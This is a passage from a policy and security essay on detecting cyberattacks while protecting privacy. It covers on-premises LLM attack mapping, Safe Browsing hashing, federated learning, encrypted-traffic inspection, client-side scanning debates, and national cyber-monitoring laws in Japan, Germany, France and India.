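*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2ATT&CK, which applies the same idea to a company's servers. The tool is designed to identify an intruder's methods, as listed in the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK, without sending logs to an outside AI company.

The system records the requests programs make to the operating system, such as to start another program or open a file. It links these events into a graph showing which led to which, then condenses the graph to the programs that ran. A language model on the organisation's own hardware uses the condensed graph to list the five most likely attack techniques, with reasons.

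Lupinacci and colleagues keep the data local because it includes user identifiers, network addresses, and commands that can contain passwords. During an attack, it also shows which machines the intruder controls and which defenses failed. The researchers cite an AI provider that left a database of chat histories and secret keys exposed on the internet, and the risk that a model trained on submitted data will later reproduce it.

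They tested the system on 347 simulated attacks on Linux machines. The best local model, gpt-oss-120b, included the right technique among its five guesses in 66.57% of cases, compared with 90.91% for Claude Sonnet 5, a cloud model. For the exact variant of a technique, the figures were 46.26% for gpt-oss-120b and 74.76% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Keeping the data confidential therefore lowered the score by about 24 percentage points, or 28 for exact variants. Part of that gap comes from the models' ages, since the local one dates from August 2025 and the cloud one from June 2026. Gemma 4, an April 2026 model with about a quarter as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, scored 65.42%.

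The model did better with less data. When the researchers gave it the raw log instead of the condensed graph, the log exceeded their length limit in 56.7% of cases, and the model ranked the right technique in its top five in only 16.4% of all cases.

The system can't detect attacks, because someone must already know when the attack happened. Each test also had only one correct answer, whereas a real intrusion usually combines several techniques. "Local" here means inside the company, where the model ran on a server with two large graphics cards. This protects the company's records from an AI provider, but the company can still see its employees' records.

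### Looking up an address without naming it

A browser that checks every site against a list of dangerous ones could give the list's operator the user's full browsing history. Google's Safe Browsing service avoids this with hashes, which are fixed-length codes calculated from a text. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but anyone can test a guess at the text by hashing it and comparing the two codes.

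The older form of the check works in four steps:

1. The browser downloads a list of partial hashes, usually the first 32 bits of each dangerous address's 256-bit hash.
2. It hashes the address the user wants and compares the first 32 bits with the list. If nothing matches, nothing leaves the device.
3. If there is a match, it sends those 32 bits to Google, which returns every full hash on its list that begins with them.
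4. The browser compares the full hashes itself and warns the user if one matches.

This check was too slow for short-lived attacks. Browsers refreshed the list every 30 to 60 minutes, while Google found that the average malicious site existed for less than ten minutes. In 2024 Chrome therefore began checking sites in real time unless they were on a stored list of sites known to be safe. It encrypts the partial hashes and sends them through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see the user's IP address but can't read the hashes, which Google receives without the address. Google expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts.

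The relay is the more important protection, because a partial hash hides a domain poorly. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit codes. If the world has 400 million registered domains, the chance that a given one shares its code with at least one other is:

1 − e^(−400 million / 4.3 billion) ≈ 9%

The other 91% of the time, Google could identify the domain by hashing every registered domain name. Single pages are harder to identify, because with 60 trillion pages, each partial hash would match about 14,000 on average. But the browser may send several partial hashes for one page, one for the domain and others for parts of the address, and together they narrow down the possible pages. If Fastly and Google pooled their records, they could also identify who made the request.

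Stronger methods exist, but they use more resources. In 2021 Dmitry Kogan and Henry Corrigan-Gibbs modified Firefox to query two servers so that neither could be used to find out anything about the address, provided the servers' operators didn't cooperate. Their system, Checklist, needed 3.3 times as much communication as Safe Browsing's older method and 9.8 times as much server computing.

### Training a shared model without pooling records

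A local detector needs to learn what attacks look like, and a single device may never have seen one. In federated learning, devices train a model together without sharing their records. A server sends each device the current model, the device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results. In the standard method, a device with more records counts for more:

new model = Σ (nₖ / n) × modelₖ

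Here nₖ is the number of records on device k, and n is the total across all devices. The server then sends out the new model, and the cycle repeats, often 100 times.

Recent tests on intrusion data show small losses of accuracy. *FedSecureFormer* (2025) trained a detector for connected vehicles across 20 participants, and it performed 1.03% worse than with central training. *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection* (2026) found a larger gap when it tested models on each participant's own kind of traffic. Accuracy fell from 99.12% with central training to 96.73% with standard averaging on a task with eight categories of traffic, and from 99.43% to 94.88% on a task with six.

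Those differences of a few percentage points mean many more mistakes. The error rate rose from 0.88% to 3.27% on the first task and from 0.57% to 5.12% on the second, where it was about nine times as high. Some of these errors only confuse one attack with another, but any that flag harmless traffic as an attack would be a serious problem on a network where nearly all traffic is harmless.

Letting each participant keep a partly personal model brought accuracy on the eight-category task back up to 99.01%. But in a broader test of how well the models generalised, the personal version scored 96.46%, while standard averaging scored 97.97%, the same as central training. A detector fitted closely to one office may be worse at recognising an attack that has so far hit only other offices.

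Training on the device takes a modest amount of time and network traffic, at least in the laboratory. In *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026), training with 100 participants took about 15 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for central training. It used 400 to 600 megabytes of traffic in total, or 4 to 6 megabytes per participant. But the experiment ran on one rented cloud machine, so the times don't include delays from slow connections or phones that are switched off.

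The known leak is that an update can reveal the records behind it. In the simplest case, a device trains one layer of a model on a single record x. The layer multiplies x by a table of weights W and adds a set of numbers b. For any row i of the table, the update contains two quantities that measure how the error L changes:

∂L/∂Wᵢ = (∂L/∂bᵢ) × x

Dividing the left side by ∂L/∂bᵢ gives x exactly, as long as ∂L/∂bᵢ isn't zero. If x described a connection by its duration, volume and port, the server could read all three. Devices normally train on many records at once, which blends them. But in 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that an attacker can start with random data, calculate the update it would produce, and adjust the data until that update matches the one the device sent. They recovered images and text this way from small batches.

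The two main defenses are secure aggregation and differential privacy. In secure aggregation, each pair of devices agrees on random numbers, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers cancel in the total, so the server can compute the sum but can't recover any single update. Differential privacy adds noise that doesn't cancel, which limits what anyone can learn about one record but usually reduces accuracy.

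An infected computer that takes part in training can train the shared model to treat the attack as normal. The 2026 system with 100 participants guards against this by comparing and grouping their models, so that the server can keep contaminated ones out of the average. The server has to see each model to do that, and secure aggregation would hide them, so an operator can't simply switch on both protections. Tolay recommends that each site also test an update on its own data and keep a way to undo it.

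### Searching traffic that stays encrypted

A gateway that decrypts staff traffic exposes all of it to inspection. BlindBox, which Justine Sherry and colleagues presented in 2015, was the first practical system to let a gateway search traffic for attack patterns without decrypting it.

1. The sender's software splits the message into short overlapping pieces and encrypts each one with an extra key, then sends these tokens alongside the normal encrypted traffic.
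2. A cryptographic exchange gives the gateway encrypted versions of its search terms. The gateway doesn't learn the key, and the computers at either end don't learn the terms.
3. The gateway compares the encrypted tokens with its encrypted terms. It learns where a term occurs but can't read the rest.
4. In one version, a match also gives the gateway the key to the whole connection, so a single false match exposes everything in it.

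BlindBox was fast once a connection was running, but setting one up with 3,000 rules took 97 seconds, which is far too slow for ordinary web browsing. It also needs changed software at both ends, and at least one end has to be honest, because malware talking to its own control server could produce false tokens.

In 2022 Paul Grubbs and colleagues instead had the user's computer send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laptop can prove to the network's gateway, for example, that an encrypted DNS lookup is not for a blocked domain, without revealing which domain it is for. Each proof took the laptop several seconds. Zombie, a 2024 successor, cut the added delay to under 300 milliseconds on ordinary hardware.

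That is still slow for a page that triggers dozens of lookups, though Zombie can let traffic through first and check the proof afterwards. Another advantage of the proofs is that the network can't easily keep its blocklist secret, because the laptop needs the rules to prove that it follows them. With BlindBox, by contrast, whoever writes the terms can add a politician's name without the user knowing.

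### The objection in *Bugs in our Pockets*

The same problem affects any detector with a target list that its operator can change. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) examine client-side scanning, in which software on everyone's device searches for material that interests the authorities and reports what it finds. They argue that local processing limits what a device discloses but not what the detector looks for. The 14 security experts include Bellovin and Diffie, who had warned a decade earlier against extending EINSTEIN to private networks.

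They were responding to Apple's plan of August 2021 to check photos on iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse before the phones uploaded them to iCloud. Each phone would compute a hash of each photo and compare it with a hidden list of hashes of the known images. The hash was designed to stay the same if someone changed the picture slightly. Apple would learn of the matches only after there were about thirty, and a person would then review them.

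Abelson and colleagues accept that Apple put serious engineering into privacy. But a government could demand that Apple add a banned protest photo to the list, lower the threshold or scan pictures that the user never uploads. Each change would be small compared with building the scanner. They compare universal scanning to wiretapping, which is limited in practice by its expense. The average US wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, while one more search on a billion phones costs almost nothing.

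The precedent they cite is Green Dam, software that China ordered onto all new PCs in 2009. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them. A bug let any website a user visited take over the computer.

Apple can already send any software to any iPhone, so a scanner adds little to its technical power, but having one makes it harder for the company to resist legal orders. A company can more easily resist an order to invent a surveillance tool than an order to add an entry to a list it already maintains. Abelson and colleagues note that Australia, Britain and the European Union already had laws that could compel companies to retarget existing scanners. Apple abandoned its plan in December 2022.

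The argument is weaker against ordinary malware detection. Abelson and colleagues distinguish antivirus software, which protects the user, from scanning that works against the user. But that distinction depends on who controls the software. Avast's antivirus products protected users but also collected their browsing records for sale. A detector on a company laptop protects the employer, who may want it to look for malware at first and later for staff who contact journalists.

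### How far the replies go

*Public target lists* work best when the targets are specific and harmless to publish. Anyone can check whether a public list of malicious domains includes a newspaper or a political party. A list of abuse images has to stay secret, and governments also classify some of their attack indicators. Attackers can learn from a published list which of their servers to abandon, although they can often find that out by testing. A machine-learning detector has no readable list of targets. Abelson and colleagues warn that someone could train a hidden target into a model, so publishing its millions of weights would reveal little about what it detects.

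*Open code* lets people see what the detector can read and send, which is better than trusting a privacy policy. Users also need a way to confirm that the published code is what runs on their device, and they still have to trust the servers. Expert reviewers can also miss harmful code. Abelson and colleagues describe an exercise in which a specialist at a US weapons laboratory hid traps in a program of fewer than 3,000 lines, and an elite NSA team couldn't find them. Openness also helps attackers. People reverse-engineered Apple's hash within about two weeks, and others soon published a tool for making harmless pictures that matched chosen hashes.

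*User control* best answers the objection about purpose. If people can see what a detector does, switch it off and remove it, they can refuse a change in what it looks for. Apple offered partial control, because users could avoid the scan by not storing photos in iCloud. However, control helps only people who notice the change, and employees rarely have it on company laptops. Malware may also switch the detector off.

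*Verifiable updates* stop an operator from secretly sending one person a different detector. The operator publishes a fingerprint of each update in a log that it can't quietly rewrite, and devices reject any update missing from the log. Google already publishes such a log for the system software on its Pixel phones. French and Dutch police once used the update server of Encrochat, a chat service popular with drug dealers, to send out an altered app, and verifiable updates would make this much harder to repeat. A log ensures that people can find out about a new detection target, but it can't stop a government from openly ordering one for everyone.

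Together, these measures would make it hard to secretly retarget a detector that has a short, readable list. None of them would stop a state from changing the target by law and forbidding users to remove the software.

### India's order to preinstall Sanchar Saathi

India came close to that position in late 2025. On November 28, its telecommunications department ordered manufacturers and importers to put a security app called Sanchar Saathi on every phone for the Indian market. According to *DoT issues directions for pre-installation* (Ministry of Communications, 2025), companies had 90 days to comply and had to make sure that the app was visible during setup and that its functions were "not disabled or restricted". They also had to try to add it to unsold phones through software updates.

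The purpose was legitimate. Users can check whether a phone's serial number (IMEI) is genuine, block a stolen phone and report suspected fraud. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, says cybersecurity incidents rose from about 1.6 million in 2023 to 2 million in 2024. For 2024, it also counts nearly 124,000 reports of "digital arrest" and related scams, in which callers typically pose as police.

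The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned that a server-side update could make the app search phones for banned apps or VPN use. Nothing in the order prevented this, according to the group's statement in NewsClick's *Sanchar Saathi*.

In *The Sanchar Saathi App*, the legal group SFLC.in reports that the Android app could request access to all text messages, the call log, stored files and the camera, and could start when the phone was turned on. Each of the app's main services already existed as a web form, and Android offers a way to confirm a phone number without access to the whole inbox. SFLC.in found that the app could be used for surveillance but found no evidence that the government had used it that way.

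The Department of Telecommunications' *Sanchar Saathi App Privacy Policy* supports the complaint about permissions. It says the Android version uses call and message logs so that people can report fraud. The iPhone version asks only for access to photos and the camera, and users report a suspicious message with a screenshot, which is less convenient but lets them choose which message the government sees. The policy also allows the department to give personal information to law enforcement agencies when the law requires it.

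Sources at Apple told Reuters that the company didn't intend to comply, according to TechRadar's *Experts "deeply concerned" by India's plan to force all smartphones*. The government withdrew the order on December 3, five days after issuing it. Jones (2025), in *Indian government uninstalls preloaded security app plan*, calls this a rare reversal and describes criticism from politicians, privacy advocates and technology companies. The Ministry of Communications' *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025) instead attributes the decision to the app's growing popularity, citing 14 million downloads and 600,000 people registering to download it in a single day. It also says that users could always remove the app, which appears inconsistent with the order's wording.

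The Sanchar Saathi case shows how much the user's control depends on law. Before the order, anyone could decline the app. The order would have removed that choice at setup. Public pressure and the reluctance of a few large companies, not any technical safeguard, restored it. The case provides no evidence about how well on-device detection works, because Sanchar Saathi wasn't a detector.

In January 2026, Dawn's *India proposes requiring smartphone makers to share source code with govt* carried a Reuters report on proposed security rules that would require phones to scan for malware periodically and keep logs for 12 months. Manufacturers would also have to tell a government center about major updates before release and let it test them. MAIT, an industry group, objected that regular scans drain the battery and that security updates can't wait. *India’s Digital Shield* (Bhushan, 2026) reports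 that the information technology ministry denied asking for source code and described the talks as routine consultation. In March, phone makers were resisting requests to preinstall six government apps, including the one for Aadhaar, the national identity system, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis (2026).

The log proposal shows a limit of keeping data on the device. A police officer who takes the phone can reach a year of records, although someone who searches a central store cannot.

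### What central analysis does better

Suppose an attacker, working from one address, tries a common password on one account at each of 10,000 organisations. Each organisation records a single failed login, which looks like a typing mistake. A central store would show all 10,000 failures coming from the same address. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that a server can group similar material across many accounts, as spam filters do with reports from millions of users, while a scanner on one device can't.

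India runs such a central system against payment fraud. Banks check a government risk indicator for phone numbers before a payment goes through. Press Information Bureau (2025) reports that the system issued alerts on more than 7 million fraudulent transactions and prevented about 4.5 billion rupees in losses, or roughly 640 rupees (7 dollars) per alert. These are the government's own figures, and they don't include the number of legitimate payments the system flagged.

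A central copy also survives when an intruder takes over a device. Someone with full control of a laptop can delete its logs or disable its detector, but can't reach records that the laptop has already sent elsewhere. An organisation can protect that evidence without reading it by storing encrypted copies and giving the key to someone outside the security team.

Investigators can search old records without collecting them all. They send a query to every machine, such as whether it has contacted a certain address in the past month, and each machine returns a yes or no. Such a query could have identified the targets of the earlier scans at NCSA if the machines had kept their own connection logs. Investigators could also use the same tool to find out which laptops had contacted the Alcoholics Anonymous website, so queries need approval just as searches of a central store do.

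Threshold reporting can find a shared attacker while revealing less. The browser company Brave helped develop one version, STAR, in 2022. In a security system built this way, each device would encrypt the address of a suspicious server and attach one piece of the key. The operator could decrypt the address only after, for example, 50 devices had reported it, and a second server would keep the operator from guessing addresses. An address that only one person had visited would stay hidden.

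The password attack on 10,000 organisations would cross that threshold immediately. A spy who uses a different server for each victim would never cross it, but a central store that compared only addresses would miss that spy too.

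## Laws that set limits before monitoring begins

An operator that decides to keep less data can later reverse that decision, and the government can order a company to add targets to its detector. A law passed in advance can prevent both, at least until parliament amends it. Japan, Germany, France and India have each written rules for national cyber monitoring.

| Country and agency | Traffic the state may take | Who approves | What the system must filter out | Who may receive the rest |
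|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Cabinet Office | Cross-border traffic | An independent commission, or the infrastructure company that agrees to share | Everything except machine data linked to attacks | Other agencies, companies and foreign governments, often in reduced form |
| Germany, foreign intelligence service | Traffic between Germany and other countries | The interior ministry, then a commission | Domestic traffic, though the rules for this were inadequate | Other agencies, including police under set conditions |
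| France, cyber agency | Traffic at an operator or host that a known threat affects | The agency itself, and the telecom regulator for the most intrusive measure | Everything except relevant technical data | The agency, which warns victims |
| India, national CERT | None directly, but companies must store logs and hand them over | Nobody outside the CERT | Nothing | The CERT, for handling and preventing incidents |

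### The standard from *Big Brother Watch*

The European Court of Human Rights set a common standard for such laws in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which its Grand Chamber decided on May 25, 2021. The case was about bulk interception, in which British intelligence copied large amounts of international traffic and searched it afterwards. The judgment binds the United Kingdom, and the court applies the same principles to Germany and France. Japan and India are outside its jurisdiction, but the standard is still useful for comparing their laws.

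The court accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, and described the process in four stages. The state first collects and briefly stores the communications, then searches them with selectors, such as an address or a malware signature. Analysts examine what the search finds, and the state keeps, uses or shares the result. The intrusion grows with each stage, so the court required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, has to authorize the operation at the start, when the state defines its purpose and scope. An independent authority also has to supervise the operation, which must be open to review afterwards.

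The British system failed on three points. A government minister approved the warrants. The applications didn't say what categories of selector the agencies would use. And no one had to give prior approval, even internally, for a selector tied to an identifiable person.

The judgment supports only part of Tene's argument. The court was not persuaded that collecting metadata is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, and it agreed that the need for safeguards is greatest when analysts look at a particular person. But in its view, the intrusion begins when the data is collected, before analysts look at anyone in particular.

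### Japan's two routes to cross-border traffic

On May 16, 2025, Japan's parliament enacted its active cyber defense law, which allows the state to act before an attack does damage. Japan Press Weekly's *Cyber defense bill becomes law, allowing gov’t to collect information without consent* (2025) reports that the Communist Party and the left-wing party Reiwa voted against it.

The law is coming into force in stages, and the first operations began on October 1, 2026. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026), police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, may now break into a server and delete harmful programs on it when they detect signs of an attack. Companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and railways, must also report attacks and tell the government which important systems they use.

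Japan has not started collecting traffic. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) gives November 23, 2027 as the date its powers to do so take effect, but that is the legal deadline, so the government could begin sooner. Until then, it must process incident reports without the detection system that is supposed to use them.

Japan's government will be able to obtain traffic in two ways. The first is an agreement with an infrastructure company, under which the government gets a copy of traffic the company sends or receives, looks for attacks in it and reports back to the company. The company's telecom carrier can copy the traffic and send it directly to government equipment. Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that signing an agreement is voluntary but that a company needs a good reason to refuse to discuss one.

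The Cabinet Office will run the collection. In its draft policy, *重要電子計算機に対する特定不正行為による被害の防止のための基本的な方針（案）*, it promises not to make agreements compulsory in practice or to penalize companies that decline. The written promise is useful, but a power company that depends on the government for its license may still feel pressure to agree.

Consent also comes from only one side of the communication. Someone who contacts the power company hasn't agreed to be monitored. This is the weakness in the American argument that an employee's log-on banner covers the people who write to that employee. Japan's law handles this problem better because it also limits which parts of the messages the government may retain.

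The second way is compulsory and needs no consent from anyone in the communication. Carriers copy traffic from equipment that connects Japan with other countries and send it to the government. 日本時事新聞's *国内で完結する通信を分析対象にするか「これから検討」 古川サイバー担当相* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, goes through the provisions:

| Direction | By agreement | Compulsory | Condition for compulsory collection |
|---|---|---|---|
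| From abroad into Japan | Yes | Yes | Suspected link to an attack |
| From Japan to another country | No | Yes | Suspected link to an attack |
| Between other countries, through Japan | No | Yes | Other methods would make the attack hard to detect |
| Within Japan | No | No | |

A carrier has to cooperate unless it has a good reason to refuse. For example, the Cabinet Office's draft would let a carrier refuse a request that exceeds its technical abilities or would probably disrupt its customers' service.

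### What Japan's filter keeps

Whichever way the traffic arrives, software has to sort it before any person can look at it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The software checks the traffic against at least two conditions, such as an IP address or a command that is linked to an attack.
2. It keeps only "machine data" that meets the conditions. *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* lists IP addresses, strings of characters that execute commands, and the dates and times of transmissions among the examples.
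3. The government immediately erases everything else.
4. It replaces details that could identify someone, such as an email address, with a code.

The government can add other kinds of machine data by ordinance if they don't reveal the essential meaning of what people communicate. According to Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), the government will use public comments and talks with the oversight commission to decide which kinds to add.

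Requiring two conditions could greatly reduce the number of harmless connections a filter keeps. Suppose carriers copy a billion harmless connections a day and 1 in 1,000 matches a listed address by chance. A filter that used only this condition would keep a million. If 1 in 1,000 of those also met an unrelated second condition, a filter that required both would keep only 1,000. In practice the conditions will often be related, which would make the reduction smaller. For example, a harmless website can share a server with a malicious one, so a visit to the first may resemble a visit to the second in several ways.

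If an employee in Tokyo visits the Alcoholics Anonymous website and its server is in the United States, the visit is cross-border traffic, and a carrier could copy it for the government. The software would have to discard the record unless it met the attack conditions, which it might if criminals had planted malware on the site. The government could then learn that a certain machine had probably visited the infected site, but not what the employee read there.

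Immediate erasure is the strongest protection in the law, because officials can't search traffic that no longer exists. It also rules out anomaly detection and searches for past intrusions. Japan has in effect chosen a national form of signature detection, which depends on incident reports and intelligence from other countries for its signatures.

The exclusion of domestic traffic does not protect all communication between people in Japan, because the law uses IP addresses to decide whether a connection crosses the border. Two people in Osaka who email each other through a service with servers abroad produce cross-border traffic, so the filter matters to them too.

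### Approval and secondary use

The Japan Active Cyber Defense Oversight Commission, an independent body, began work on April 1, 2026. The government needs its approval before any compulsory collection, but only has to notify it of an agreement. The commission can also inspect how agencies handle the data. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* describes it as an "Article 3 commission", a type of Japanese agency that is legally independent of the ministries.

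As written, the compulsory route meets the European court's requirement for independent authorization at the start. The law also names the main kinds of selector, which the British warrants did not do. The agreement route is weaker because no outside body approves it beforehand.

Agencies may normally use the selected data only to prevent harm from attacks that involve foreign systems. However, the government may put data obtained through an agreement with a company to other uses if the company gives further consent. A draft from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) narrows this exception by requiring that the consent specify the data, the user and the purpose, and that the new purpose help protect important computers. The draft expressly rules out criminal investigation. It deals separately with requests made under other laws, so this limit alone doesn't determine what happens when police ask for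 the data under a different statute.

Results can go to other agencies, foreign governments, infrastructure companies, software vendors and the public. To limit what each one learns, the government prepares three versions of its analysis. The full version can contain data from communications. The second leaves that data out, and the third leaves out other secrets as well. For example, a vendor can learn about a software weakness it needs to repair without seeing whose connection revealed it.

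The results can also help police and the military choose servers to break into. The テレ朝NEWS television report *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) quotes a senior official comparing that power to the ability to strike enemy bases. Japan therefore separates defensive monitoring from policing less strictly than Tene recommended, though it limits what police and soldiers may do with the data.

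### The constitutional objection

Article 21 of Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications. The Communist lawmaker Satoshi Inoue argued in parliament that the law violates this guarantee by letting the government collect personal information without users' consent. Japan Press Weekly, an outlet close to Japan's progressive movements, adds in *Gov’t strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) that police can enter servers without a court warrant and that the exception for other uses invites abuse.

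The Japanese government answers that the law restricts the secrecy of communications only as far as the public interest makes unavoidable. The Cabinet Office gives three reasons: the collection serves an important purpose, software removes everything except machine data before anyone sees it, and the commission checks that agencies follow the rules. In March 2026, when the cabinet set the October start date, government spokesman Minoru Kihara said the system gave "sufficient consideration" to secrecy and privacy. *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (Jiji Press, 2026), which reported his answer, also listed communications within Japan among those the state would monitor, but the law excludes them.

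*我が国における能動的サイバー防御法制の動向* (2026), a legal briefing from KDDI総合研究所, a telecom company's research institute, quotes a 2024 expert panel on why an ordinary warrant wouldn't work. To prevent an attack, the government has to start looking before any crime occurs, so it usually can't tell a judge in advance which communications the attack will use. This is a good reason for a different kind of approval, and the European court accepted a similar one. But it doesn't explain why a judge couldn't approve the selectors and the equipment to be tapped, as the commission will.

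Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* raises a different doubt, that AI may identify people from patterns in addresses and connection records that look impersonal. The website test by Guan and colleagues supports this concern, but their model had complete connections, while Japan's filter should erase nearly all of them. The doubt therefore applies mainly to the data that remains, especially if agencies combine it with other records. The government's draft encourages the use of AI, so the commission will have to examine what the software infers from the data as well as which data it keeps.

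### The push to include domestic traffic

The government came under pressure to widen the law within weeks of the October start. Associated Press' *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026) reports that intruders had broken into dozens of companies and government agencies. On October 27 an opposition leader, Yuichiro Tamaki, warned that the new system might already be out of date. According to 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026), he argued that attackers can use AI without restrictions and defenders can't, and he called for the law to be revised.

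On October 20, the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed considering the use of domestic communications where foreign-related traffic isn't enough to prevent harm. On November 6, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered a study of possible amendments, without saying whether they should cover domestic traffic. Three days later, *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026) reported that the government and its allies in parliament were considering amendments that would cover it.

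Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister in charge, was more cautious, saying on November 10 that the government was only about to start examining the question. He pointed out that even traffic from abroad had raised many issues when parliament debated the law, and that nobody yet knew what problems the original system would have in operation. He added that the government could also get more information by inviting more companies into its threat-sharing council. The law calls for a review about three years after collection begins.

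Recorded Future cites Japanese government data showing 686.2 billion attack-related packets in 2024, 99.4% of them from foreign addresses. This suggests that the existing law covers most of the problem, though a packet count may overstate its coverage because one noisy scanner can send more packets than a hundred careful spies. Careful attackers also hide behind machines in the victim's own country, as Volt Typhoon did by sending its traffic through hijacked home and office routers in the United States. A filter applied only at the border would miss the last part of such a route.

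If Japan includes domestic traffic, it will lose the only exclusion that doesn't depend on software working properly. The system would cover nearly everyone in the country, and any error in the filter or the list of selectors would affect far more people. The threat-sharing council can expand without this risk, and Furukawa's third point is a good reason to expand it first.

### What Germany's Constitutional Court struck down

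While Japan's active cyber defense bill was before parliament, Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer who campaigns against secrecy laws, asked whether its drafters had seriously considered a recent German ruling. He compared the bill with that ruling point by point in a February 2025 presentation, *能動的サイバー防御法案は、インターネット常時監視法案・サイバー版先制攻撃法案だ!* (海渡, 2025).

The case concerned the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. In 2015 parliament had allowed it to search traffic between Germany and other countries for signs of serious malware attacks from abroad. Unlike surveillance under Section 702 in the United States, which begins with particular foreign targets, this "strategic" surveillance uses search terms and needs no suspicion against anyone.

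In its decision of October 8, 2024, the Constitutional Court accepted the power in principle. Attacks on computer systems can endanger the state and essential services, so the court saw an overriding public interest in detecting them early. But it found that four parts of the design violated the constitutional secrecy of telecommunications:

- **Domestic traffic.** The BND can pick up communications between two people in Germany along with international ones, and the law had no adequate rules for removing them.
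- **Private life.** The law banned search terms that touch the most private areas of life, but the ban didn't fully protect foreigners abroad.
- **Records of the surveillance.** The BND had to delete its documentation so early that a later check might find nothing to examine.
- **Oversight.** The G 10 Commission, which approves the surveillance, has members who serve in an honorary capacity. The court required a more professional body, closer to a court.

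The first point matters for any country that promises to exclude domestic traffic. Routing makes domestic traffic hard to separate from international traffic, so the promise is of little use without a rule for finding and deleting it. Japan's law at least has such a rule. The third point supports Tien's objection to destroying the EINSTEIN records.

The court let the BND keep using the power under restrictions until December 31, 2026. The power lapses then unless a replacement is in force. By December 2025, the chancellor's office had drafted a wider reform of the BND's powers, prompted partly by the court's limits. German media reported that the draft would let the BND store the content of international communications for up to six months, which could expand what it keeps. The ruling doesn't affect the BSI's 18-month store of coded logs, which has a different legal basis.

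### French probes at operators and hosts

France gives monitoring powers to ANSSI, its national cyber agency, which is part of the prime minister's administration and separate from the intelligence services. A 2018 law allows telecom operators to run detectors on their own networks using technical markers that ANSSI supplies, such as the address of an attacker's server. It also allows ANSSI to place its own probe on an operator's network or a hosting company's systems.

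ANSSI may place a probe only if it knows of a threat to public authorities or essential services. The probe may stay only as long as it takes to understand the threat. Specially authorized staff may analyze only the relevant technical data, and the law forbids any other use of it.

This is narrower than a permanent sensor on a national backbone, because ANSSI has to start from a known threat and can't leave a probe in place in case one appears. But a probe at a large hosting provider can scan the traffic of thousands of websites while looking for one attacker, and the sites' visitors are unlikely to hear about it.

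The telecom regulator, Arcep, acts as the outside check. ANSSI decides by itself whether to use an ordinary probe and informs Arcep. Arcep can examine the operation, tell ANSSI to stop it or delete data, and take ANSSI to France's highest administrative court if it refuses. A 2023 law allowed ANSSI to collect fuller data from an affected network or system, but only if Arcep agrees in advance.

Arcep understands networks, so it can tell whether a probe in a certain place would collect more data than ANSSI needs. The weaker check on ordinary probes would probably fall short of the European court's standard if France used them for bulk interception. That check is easier to defend for short, targeted operations, because the threat that justifies a probe may be gone by the time an outside body has approved it.

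### India's order to keep the records

The Indian government ordered companies to keep the records themselves and did not build a national sensor. Its national CERT, known as CERT-In, issued the directions on April 28, 2022. They impose three main duties on service providers, data centers, companies and government bodies.

- **Six-hour reporting.** An organization has to report an incident within six hours of noticing it.
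- **180 days of logs.** It must keep the logs of all its computer systems for a rolling period of 180 days and provide them with a report or when CERT-In orders it to.
- **Customer records.** VPN services, which hide a user's address by sending traffic through another server, have to record customers' names, contact details, assigned addresses and reasons for using the service. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. Cloud providers and data centers have the same duty.

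These rules help investigators. Logs kept for 180 days would cover the month-old scans in the NCSA case, and customer records can link an attacker's address to a person. CERT-In may demand information only to respond to or prevent cyber incidents. But it decides for itself whether a demand meets that condition, and no judge, regulator or commission has to approve the order. Refusing can lead to up to a year in prison.

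India's design also has no equivalent of Japan's filter, so a company has to store its logs whether or not they contain anything suspicious. Because thousands of companies hold the records, CERT-In can't search all of them at once. This protects people from mass searches, but not from an order about one person, since the company can search its logs by name. India also doesn't require independent authorization at the start, which is the European court's first requirement.

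The VPN rule is the hardest to justify as cyber defense. It reverses the purpose of a service that many people use to keep their browsing private, and its effect on attackers is doubtful because they could avoid it by choosing a foreign service. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in 2022, and either offered customers Indian addresses from servers abroad or left the market. CERT-In later clarified that the rule doesn't cover VPNs that companies run for their own staff.

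The six-hour deadline gets a warning to other possible victims sooner, but a company that has barely started its investigation may send raw logs with names still in them, or state a guess as fact, as the Illinois fusion center did. New Jersey allows its public bodies 72 hours. Japan is moving closer to India's deadline, since Takaichi wants infrastructure companies to report within hours if possible and on the same day at the latest. A short first report without personal details, followed by a fuller one, would give most of the benefit with less risk.

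In 2023 India also exempted CERT-In from its freedom of information law, so citizens can't use that law to find out how often the agency demands logs or what it does with them.

### Rules for ordinary response teams

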